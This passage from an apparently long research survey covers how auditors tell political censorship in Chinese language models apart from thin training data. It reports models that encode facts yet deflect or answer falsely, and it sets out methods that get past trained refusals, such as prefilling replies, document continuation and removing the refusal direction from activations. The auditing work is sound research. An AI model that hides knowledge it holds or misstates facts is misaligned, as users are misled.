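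That last question called him "the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo", so the model gave a false account even though the prompt included the most important fact about him. It may have been trained to avoid the truth about Liu, but a weak model that knew nothing else about him could also guess from the words "Peace Prize" that he worked on nuclear weapons and international politics. That would fit Pan and Xu's note about sparse knowledge. Checking how the same model described equally obscure laureates whom no one censors would help distinguish between these explanations.

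### What the less-sensitive questions rule out

Pan and Xu marked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive, including questions about Mao Zedong, Xi Jinping, China's charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On these 30, the gap in refusals between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller, and answer lengths were similar apart from GPT-4o's long answers. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, or if their makers were serving a market with different tastes, the models should have done worse on these questions too.

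The same pattern appears in individual models. With refusals excluded, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on the 30 less-sensitive questions and 405 on the full set, a drop of 185. GPT-3.5's averaged about 545 and 515, a drop of 30. DeepSeek's drop was therefore about 155 characters larger, and the difference would probably be greater if the full set didn't also include the 30 less-sensitive questions.

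This is good evidence against a general weakness in the Chinese models, but much poorer evidence against missing data. Pan and Xu first selected the 30 less-sensitive topics by judgment, then searched Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to confirm that information on each was available there. These topics are therefore also the ones with plenty of Chinese text. Many of the others, such as a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu or the 2009 Shishou incident, are both censored and obscure. A model trained on censored or filtered text would do well on Mao and badly on Pantu, and so would a model trained to suppress information about protests.

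The refusals are harder to explain by missing training text, since a model that lacks information is more likely to make up an answer than to apologise. But Pan and Xu count "I do not know" as a refusal, so some of BaiChuan's 60 percent refusal rate could come from real gaps in its knowledge.

Pan and Xu also compared models released before and after China's rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the rules and refused 10 percent of the questions. The Chinese models released later refused 32 to 60 percent, while the American models hardly changed. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but it rests on a single early model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

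They conclude that Chinese companies intentionally restrict political answers to comply with the government, and call this a conjecture that "remains valid" after their checks. That seems fair, since they also warn about causation and allow that training data and engineering choices may have contributed. Their results make some China-specific cause very likely, but don't show whether it acted through the training text, post-training or a filter.

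### Why a gap between languages settles little

Pan and Xu also asked every model except Ernie Bot the questions in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. They argue that if censored Chinese text were the main cause, the language of the question should have mattered more.

That argument counts against scarcity in Chinese text alone as the explanation, but not against filtering. A developer who removes a topic from its training data would presumably remove the English documents too. The model would then do badly in both languages, which would also produce a small gap between languages and a large one between countries of origin.

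Another problem is that some translations use different terms for the same event. The English version uses "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre", while the Chinese uses "June Fourth Incident". The English also has "Great Chinese Famine" where the Chinese has the official phrase "three years of difficulty". Where the English wording is harsher, it may have caused refusals in English and so made the gap between the languages look smaller than it is.

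A larger gap wouldn't have settled the matter either, because worse answers in Chinese could come from scarce Chinese text or from post-training that makes the model respond differently depending on the language of the prompt. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest example of a gap that scarcity can't explain. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutrally worded prompts about demographic groups in English and none in Swahili, although far more text exists in English. The likely explanation is that developers do most of their safety training in English, so the model learned to react to particular English words. GLM-Z1's refusals in Chinese but not English could have a similar origin.

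The direction of the language effect also depends on what an auditor counts. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, answers favouring the government's account rose from 5.85 to 15.98 percent, with increases in every model, including the two non-Chinese ones. Refusals fell from 4.87 to 3.38 percent.

Comparing two scripts for the same language removes some of these difficulties. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* compares Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, with Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and finds signs of censorship bias in every model tested. Poor general ability in Chinese can't explain a difference between scripts, but the source text or post-training done mainly in Simplified characters still could.

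### Separating suppression from ordinary safety refusals

An auditor can find out whether a model avoids a topic or only a provocative request by keeping the topic and removing the request. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* describes such an experiment with seven models and 3,600 prompts. Half the prompts came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half adapted prompts about Chinese politics to six countries, including China. A DeepSeek model rewrote the material to make each prompt explicit.

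The topic-only version of each prompt is "Can you answer questions about [topic]?", and a complete refusal counts as censorship. The last column also includes partial refusals, in which a model hedges or objects but still gives some answer.

| Model | Refused explicit prompt | Refused topic-only question | Refused topic-only question fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
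| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 21.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Llama 70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 16.6% |

Most refusals disappeared when the provocative wording was removed, which suggests that ordinary safety training caused most of them. The researchers still conclude that DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 8B "actively apply censorship policies". This is unconvincing for Llama 3.1, because 87 percent of its outputs in the topic-only test were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the calculation leaves those out. Complete refusals made up only 3.45 percent of all its outputs.

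The evidence against DeepSeek is stronger because its model is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B and can be compared with the original. DeepSeek's version refused fewer of the explicit prompts than Llama did but about twelve times as many of the topic-only questions, so DeepSeek's training seems to have made some topics themselves a reason to refuse. However, if partial refusals are counted, Llama's topic-only rate is slightly higher than DeepSeek's.

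The experiment also covered only politically sensitive topics, so it doesn't show how often these models would decline the same question about a benign topic such as gardening. And a model that agrees to answer questions about a topic may still refuse when it is actually asked one.

The researchers also tried erasing political content from the activations of two small models. Refusals of the explicit prompts fell from 63.1 to 14.9 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.0 to 9.4 percent in OLMo. The political content may have been triggering the refusals, but some of the drop may reflect damage to the models, because the same procedure made a third model, the safety classifier LlamaGuard 3, fail completely.

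### Comparison models have their own restrictions

A difference-in-differences analysis assumes that the comparison model is neutral, but American models often aren't. *An Export We Don't Want*, by the independent Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a test of ten commercial models, most of them American. The models refused 34 percent of requests for material criticising the authorities in countries that punish such criticism, compared with 14 percent for freer countries.

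In *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that individual models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning referred to criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. Fortune (2026) reported that the Board could not determine what caused the gap.

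If an auditor compared a Chinese model with Claude Sonnet 4 on requests like these, the subtraction would remove much of the effect the auditor was looking for, but it would remove none if the comparison were Grok 4 Fast.

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared four Chinese and four American models on 58 political requests and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models' excess refusal of political requests was 18.4 points. To check whether chance could explain it, the researchers divided the eight models into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways, and about a quarter of the divisions gave an excess at least that large. When they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, the excess fell to −0.9 points.

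Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at international users differed from those aimed at domestic users. An auditor should therefore calculate the excess against several comparison models separately, because an average over a country's models can hide that one or two of them produce the whole result.

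### Changing only the country

Liu and colleagues got a much clearer result by comparing each model's responses to different versions of the same request. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing about a policy, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in invented towns such as Kingsport and Fairhaven.

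| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% refused | 28.5% refused |
| Four American models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% refused | 0.3% refused |

When a request concerned China instead of a foreign democracy, the Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 62.1 points and the American models' by 22.9, a difference of 39.2 points. General caution can't explain the rise within a model, because the task stays the same. Missing knowledge is also an unlikely cause, since a model that can plan a petition drive in a fictional town doesn't need special knowledge to plan one in Beijing. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

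Safety training may contribute to the refusals, since organising a protest is more dangerous in Beijing than in Atlanta, and a model could refuse in order to protect the user. Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The Chinese models refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government, which should carry little risk, and 41.7 percent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. Both figures are averages over all three settings. Liu and colleagues stress that their experiment can't show when in development the restriction arose.

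Questions of fact are harder to match, because changing the country changes the facts. An auditor needs matched controls: questions similar to the sensitive ones in form, difficulty and expected familiarity, but on topics that no one has reason to suppress. Frank's 32 pairs, for example, include Xinjiang matched with the American internment of people of Japanese descent, and Tibet matched with Western Sahara. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 questions neutrally, so neither side of the pairs was too provocative for a typical Western model to answer. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Party-sensitive question and answered its counterpart.

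That standard is easy to meet when a researcher tries many models, since a single erratic answer is enough. The pairs also match events by type but not by how much people have written about them. A Chinese model's training data may include far more text about Tibet than about Western Sahara, or far less about Tiananmen than about Kent State. The comparison can't distinguish suppression from scarce training data until the auditor estimates those amounts.

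## Estimating what a model should know from how often a topic appears in text

A model that fails on questions about the 2009 Shishou incident may have been trained on very little text about it. To test this, an auditor predicts how well the model would do if only the amount of text mattered, then checks whether it does worse.

The auditor chooses a few hundred questions on topics that no one has reason to suppress, estimates how many documents mention each fact, and records whether the model answers correctly. The auditor then plots accuracy against the number of documents, estimates that number for the suspect topic, and reads the expected accuracy off the curve. The residual is the actual accuracy minus the expected accuracy. If it is close to zero, scarcity is enough to explain the failures, but if it is large and negative, scarcity probably isn't the whole explanation.

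### How closely accuracy follows frequency

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the documents in public training sets that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large model of the time, answered 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 percent when about 10,000 did.

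On another set of questions, people did best on the ones with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model did badly on them too. Filtering out a topic that was already rare may therefore leave no residual to detect.

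Newer models know much more, but frequency still matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. They used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a proxy for the amount of training text. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

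score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the constants), S is the number of works, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

| Model size | 100 works | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
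| 70 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

An auditor shouldn't use these numbers as a standard for other models or other kinds of fact. The study covers only scholarly references in English, and Smith and colleagues say that references may be more common in training data than other kinds of fact. The formula also leaves about 40 percent of the variation unexplained, and same-sized models with different training differed by up to 0.23. The auditor therefore needs to fit a separate curve for each suspect model.

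Even very large models score lower on topics that fewer works cover. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32.

A model may also do badly on the suspect topic because it does badly on everything. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open-weight models on questions at seven levels of obscurity and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. An auditor can therefore check whether a model is roughly as accurate on such questions as others of its size.

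The questions are less suitable for a censorship audit because Li dropped any that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This filter could remove the questions that a strong model fails because of suppression. Li also warns that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge.

### Facts that a model has learned but doesn't recall

A model may have learned a fact even if it answers a question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the answer, then either let it continue or asked about the missing fact. If the model was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the weights. They counted it as known only if the model could also usually answer four ordinary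 questions about it, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at that club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent directly, and 11 to 12 percent even when they could reason before answering.

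Rarity had a much larger effect on recall than on encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least viewed. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Smaller models lacked many more facts altogether. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, compared with 23 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version.

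These ordinary recall failures can look like suppression, because the model has the fact and doesn't state it. Reasoning models recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly when they reasoned before answering. If a fact about a dissident appears only after reasoning, the auditor has to check how often the same happens with equally rare facts about uncontroversial people. The auditor also has to ask these control questions in the same direction and allow the same amount of reasoning.

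The scoring of refusals also affects the result. Calderon and colleagues left non-answers out of their accuracy figures and excluded a fact if every response was a non-answer or only partly correct. This made little difference on their uncontroversial questions, but in a censorship audit it would remove the facts that a model always refuses to discuss. The auditor should calculate accuracy once with refusals counted as failures and once without them. If the gap disappears when refusals are left out, refusals caused it, and the remaining answers give no sign of missing knowledge.

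### Counting the text when the training data is public

The best counts come from training data that developers have published in full. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one model with such data and names Marin and Apertus as others. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine for training sets this large. It sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow, which groups all occurrences of a phrase together, and the size of the group is the count. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a different index for exact searches at internet scale.

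*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method to find passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents in a few seconds. These include the post-training examples, which taught the model how to answer, so an auditor could search them for a stock refusal. A matching document may not have caused the answer, and a failed search doesn't prove that the information was absent, because the same fact can appear in other words.

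Searching for a topic by name can miss relevant passages and return irrelevant ones. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labels mentions of people, places and organisations in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and compares searches based on these labels with ordinary text searches. A text search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "Buffalo", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. As the searches returned more passages, the share about the right subject fell to 84 percent for exact names and to 27 percent when the search included aliases and ignored capital letters. It stayed above 97 percent for searches based on the labels.

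The same problem affects political topics. A search for "Tiananmen Square" also returns travel guides, and a search for "June Fourth Incident" misses accounts that use another name. Writers who expect censorship may use euphemisms that no list of aliases includes.

Counting only passages that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Liu Xiaobo and the Nobel Peace Prize, excludes some irrelevant passages. In the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained, this count predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did. The count is still imprecise, however. Of 300 documents found this way that Kandpal and colleagues checked, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

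### Estimating the count when the training data is secret

The developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM publish weights but not their full training data, so an auditor needs a substitute. Public web collections are probably the best substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared four English-language training sets and Wikipedia, and found that a fact common in one was usually common in the others. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means identical order.

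Those figures come from English trivia, so they don't show that a Chinese company's collection has similar political content to a public one. Counting documents also doesn't show what they say, and many of the Chinese ones may come from state media, as Waight and colleagues found in a public training set.

Wikipedia is easier to search, and an auditor can compare its language editions, but it is a less representative sample. The lowest correlations in Kandpal and colleagues' comparison all involved Wikipedia. The Chinese edition is an especially poor guide to what mainland websites contain because the Chinese government has blocked it. Page views measure how many people read about a subject rather than how much has been written about it.

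A model's tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, gives some evidence about the developer's own data. Most developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces of text, so the order of the merges shows what was common in the text they used. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate that 39 percent of the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. Such an estimate could help an auditor decide how much weight to give counts in each language, but it doesn't reveal how much text covered a particular event.

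In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a phrase's position in the vocabulary to estimate how often it appears in the training text. On a public collection, they estimated that spam such as pornography and gambling advertisements made up 3.13 percent of the Chinese text, when the true figure was 2.14 percent. The method gives a range for each phrase's frequency. The true frequency almost always fell within that range for three of four test collections, but only 60 to 69 percent of the time for the fourth, using ranges taken from another collection.

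Few names are common enough to have their own token, so the absence of a token for a dissident's name means little. The presence of one would show that the name was common in the text used to build the tokenizer. The model may still not have learned about the person, because developers can build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, or filter the text in between. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained 88 percent of ordinary long Chinese tokens but only 44 percent of the spam ones.

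An auditor can also try to estimate frequencies from the model's weights. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that when pairs such as Miles Davis and the trumpet appear often in the training data, a simple linear formula can usually reproduce how the model gets from one to the other. The paper used how well that formula fits to predict how often names appeared in the training data. For single names, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count about 65 to 70 percent of the time.

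Some estimates were far too low. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in one collection, but the method estimated 131 when the relation was between her and Prince Harry, and 5,826 when it was between her and Prince William. Predictions for pairs of names, which an auditor needs most, were barely better than guessing the average. Post-training might also change the representations that the method measures, so the method would be safer to use on a base model.

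The residual depends on which collection the auditor uses to count documents. Suppose a developer removed every document about a protest from its training data. A count in that filtered data is zero, so the curve predicts failure and the residual is close to zero. If the auditor counts documents on the public web instead, the protest may look well documented, and the model's score will fall far below the curve. The public count is therefore better for checking whether too little text existed on the topic. When the training data is available, comparing the two counts can reveal the filtering.

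### A worked example

The simplest version of the test uses matched controls instead of a full curve. The auditor pairs each question on the suspect topic with one on an unsuspicious topic, chosen so that both answers appear in about the same number of public documents. The following numbers are invented.

| | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-matched controls | 100 | 70 | 70% |
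| Target questions | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The gap is 55 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance with different questions of the same kind, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.058

or nearly 6 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 66 points, so chance in the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the gap.

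This calculation treats the 100 questions in each group as independent. If they cover only ten events, and the model gets either all or none of the questions about an event right, each group has only ten independent observations. The standard error would be about 18 points. The gap would still be clear, but a gap of 25 points would not.

Errors in the document counts could also explain the 55-point gap. BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in documents, and Smith and colleagues' formula gives a rise of at most 11.5 points on their scale for the same increase. If the suspect model's curve is similarly steep, a tenfold overestimate of the target documents would explain only about a fifth of the gap, and explaining all of it would require an overestimate by a factor of around 100,000. The suspect model's curve may be steeper, so it is worth fitting one even when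 the controls are matched.

Topics also differ for reasons that neither chance nor frequency explains. In the middle of Smith and colleagues' range, scores typically differed from the prediction by about 0.18. If accuracy varied by a similar 18 points from topic to topic, a 55-point gap would still be unusual, but a 20-point gap would not be, even though it is more than three times the standard error in the first calculation. The auditor should therefore calculate residuals for several dozen ordinary topics and count how many fall as far below the curve as the suspect one.

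A gap that survives these checks is good evidence against ordinary scarcity, but it doesn't distinguish filtering from suppression.

### Whether the errors vary

Wrong answers may also help distinguish an incidental gap from a deliberate omission. A model that doesn't know when a protest took place often gives a different year each time, while a model trained to deflect may repeat the same sentence. To check this, the auditor asks each question perhaps 20 times at a temperature above zero, groups answers that mean the same thing, and compares the number of groups for target questions and matched controls.

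A repeated wrong answer is weak evidence without that comparison. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions where a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its most likely response. They tested Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on ordinary trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

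Ordinary post-training also makes answers more uniform. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked models each question ten times. For 28.5 percent of questions, all ten of Qwen3-14B's answers fell into a single group, compared with 1.0 percent for its base model. The rate was only 5.5 percent for a small Llama model and 1.0 percent for Mistral-7B, so an auditor can't use one model's rate as the standard for another. The rate also depends on how the answers are grouped. On a larger test, one method put all the answers in a single group for 40 percent of questions, and another for 79 percent.

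Comparing models can help identify ordinary errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same kind of mistake. So if several Chinese models give the same false account of a dissident, they probably didn't each guess it independently. But they may have learned it from the same source text, or one may be a fine-tuned version of another. Li uses shared wrong answers about rare facts to detect models that are related in this way.

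Identical wording across answers doesn't distinguish a trained deflection from real ignorance if the developer has trained the model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, because both then produce the same words every time. The auditor can still compare how often the model says this about the suspect topic and about control topics that are equally rare in text. The model's activations may also show whether it recognises the topic's name.

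Very weak models also repeat themselves. When Smith and colleagues asked the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for references on political science, eight of the nine it gave were the same book with different publication years. Conversely, a suppressed model can produce varied errors if its training rewards any false answer over the true one.

The content of a repeated answer is often more informative than the repetition. A wrong date that appears 20 times could be an ordinary mistake. But if the model answers questions about a date, a death toll and a person's name with the same paragraph about social stability, and doesn't do this on the matched controls, ignorance is a much less likely explanation.

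## Testing whether the model can state the missing facts

When a model does worse on a topic than the amount of training text about it predicts, the auditor can try other prompts to get the missing facts. Suppose a model doesn't state why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008, but another prompt gets it to name Charter 08, the pro-democracy manifesto he helped to write. If the second prompt didn't mention the manifesto, the model almost certainly learned about it in training, so missing data can't explain the first response.

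Failing to get a fact out of a model shows much less than succeeding, because a different prompt might have worked. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if the model answers an equivalent question correctly, and a "confabulation" if the answer stays wrong under any change short of retraining. One correct answer establishes a semantic illusion, but a verdict of confabulation is always provisional because nobody can try every prompt.

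Elicitation can fail even when the model certainly has the knowledge. In one experiment in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model gives hints about a secret word it was trained not to say. When the researchers asked for the word directly, the methods they tried were largely ineffective. Writing the start of the model's reply for it worked very well on two other models, one with a secret instruction and one that concealed the user's gender.

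A correct answer also has to be hard to guess, even if the model repeats it. If a model doesn't know the year of a protest and gives the same one of ten plausible years in 20 answers, it has a one-in-ten chance of being right all 20 times. Correct answers about several unrelated facts are better evidence. With five facts, each with a one-in-ten chance of a lucky guess, a model that knew none of them would get three or more right less than 1 percent of the time. Names, dates and places count for more than general statements such as "the police made arrests", because they are harder to guess.

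### Ninety questions about censored topics

Casademunt and colleagues presented the most detailed test of this kind at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong and COVID-19. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores and used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

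The researchers also needed a list of the facts a good answer would contain. GPT-4.1-mini, which is accurate on such questions, answered each one 20 times. Other models split its answers into single claims and checked them, and the researchers dropped any claim that appeared in fewer than three of the 20 answers. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question.

The tests used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also accepts images. Each model answered every question ten times under each method, and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. In the pooled results, a fact counts as stated if more of the ten answers state it than contradict it.

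Asking several times, with no special method, drew out more of the facts. An average answer from Qwen3-32B contained 44.9 percent of them, while ten answers together contained 68.8 percent. For the smaller model, the share rose from 14.1 to 26.5 percent.

### What the elicitation methods added

Casademunt and colleagues tried methods that change the instructions or format of the prompt, fill the conversation with earlier questions and answers, train the model further, or alter its activations. The table gives the pooled results as percentages of the reference facts.

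| Method | Qwen3-32B: stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Instruction to be honest or neutral | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Writing the start of the reply | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Having the model continue the user's message | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Having the model continue a document | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
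| Sixteen example questions and answers | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Honesty training on unrelated subjects | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| Removing the activation direction for refusal | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Pushing activations towards truthfulness | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for reference | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

No method worked best on both models, so an auditor should try several. Honesty training was by far the most effective on the smaller model but only average on the larger one. Telling the smaller model to act as a neutral encyclopedia hardly helped and doubled its refusals, from 17.6 to 35.4 percent.

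Some of the methods probably work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. The 16 examples were the model's own truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions, but replacing them with random chat also helped, and 32 examples did worse than 16. Training on ordinary instructions helped as well. None of the training data in the reported tests concerned the censored topics, so the training can't have taught the models the facts.

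The document method has a more mundane advantage: it produces longer text, which has more room for facts. But the share of its answers containing a falsehood also fell, from 36.6 to 16.9 percent in Qwen3-32B, and length wouldn't explain that drop.

A model can state more facts without stating fewer falsehoods. The 16 examples raised the share of facts in the smaller model's average answer from 14.1 to 33.7 percent, but 48.4 percent of its answers contained a falsehood, slightly more than before. An auditor who stops at the first true statement would miss these falsehoods. A model can also stay biased after its refusals are removed. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), a Qwen model that had refused 23 of 27 requests about 1989 refused none after the change, but was still biased about Taiwan.

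Two of the methods also worked on three much larger models. The figures are again the percentage of facts stated in ten answers.

| Model | No method | Continuing a document | Sixteen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 could state nearly all of the facts but normally stated about a quarter of them, which is hard to explain by missing data. Casademunt and colleagues left out the version of R1 based on Llama 70B because it produced far fewer falsehoods than the full model. Naseh and colleagues also found almost no censorship in that version, but both groups' question sets may have missed the same topics that it refuses to discuss.

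### How the choice of questions affects the result

Casademunt and colleagues chose which questions to keep by scoring Qwen3-32B's answers, with 0 for a false answer, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. A question that drew four false answers and one correct one averaged 20, while one that the model always refused averaged 50. The selection favoured low scores, so it favoured questions that the model answered falsely, often with an occasional correct answer, over ones it always refused. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred this mixture. But an occasional correct answer is already a sign of knowledge, so they were likely to find more signs of it in the questions they kept.

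Other choices also favored well-known facts. The prompt for writing the questions specified the "most iconic, widely-recognized aspects" of each topic, and the rule about three answers out of 20 removed facts that even GPT-4.1-mini seldom mentions. A model could therefore know almost everything on such a list without knowing anything about the protest in Pantu.

This doesn't weaken the evidence that the models know these facts, but it means the 85 percent for Qwen3-32B isn't an estimate of how often a censored model's failures conceal knowledge. To estimate that, an auditor has to choose the questions before seeing any answers and keep the ones the model always refuses.

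### Asking the model to check its own answers

A model may also be able to recognise its own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its earlier answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 80.9 percent of the untruthful ones and wrongly flagged 8.3 percent of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 89.8 percent and 6.1 percent, respectively.

The smaller model's results depended heavily on how the question was asked. When its answers seemed to come from another model, it flagged 95.5 percent of the untruthful ones and 29.0 percent of the truthful ones. When a follow-up question asked whether its last response had been inaccurate, it said yes for only 20.5 percent of the untruthful answers but 51.6 percent of the truthful ones, which is worse than chance.

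These figures leave out ambiguous answers, such as those that stated most of the facts but contradicted one. A more basic limit is that a model can know an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, as *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, a model might flag a paragraph about harmony in Xinjiang because it reads like propaganda. The auditor should therefore ask the model to correct the error, and count only the specific facts in the correction.

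### Comparing the written reasoning with the answer

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an auditor can look for facts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from China Digital Times's archive of censored articles and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics they expected no one to censor, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal.

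Twelve of the 646 prompts produced neither reasoning nor an answer. DeepSeek's service blocked four of them with an error message and returned empty text for the other eight. For another 72 prompts, about 11 percent, the reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but the answer contained none.

None of the 20 comparison topics had this result, but that is weak evidence by itself. If the true rate for those topics were also 11 percent, there would still be about a 10 percent chance of seeing no cases in 20. Qiu and colleagues also found that a smaller proportion of keywords carried over from the reasoning to the answer on sensitive topics than on comparison topics. The difference was statistically significant for both specific events and general themes.

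This suggests that R1 deflects on some of these topics, but not that it knows anything about them. The keywords came from the prompt, and written reasoning often restates the question, so a model that had learned nothing about an event could repeat the event's name while reasoning and then answer about something else.

Qiu and colleagues also estimated what R1 would have said without suppression. They prompted another model, DeepSeek-V3, with R1's reasoning and treated the output as the expected answer. R1's actual answers often lacked words that appeared in the expected answers, such as "objective", "dimension", "suggestion", "improve" and "transparency". The researchers interpret this as avoidance of facts and evaluation.

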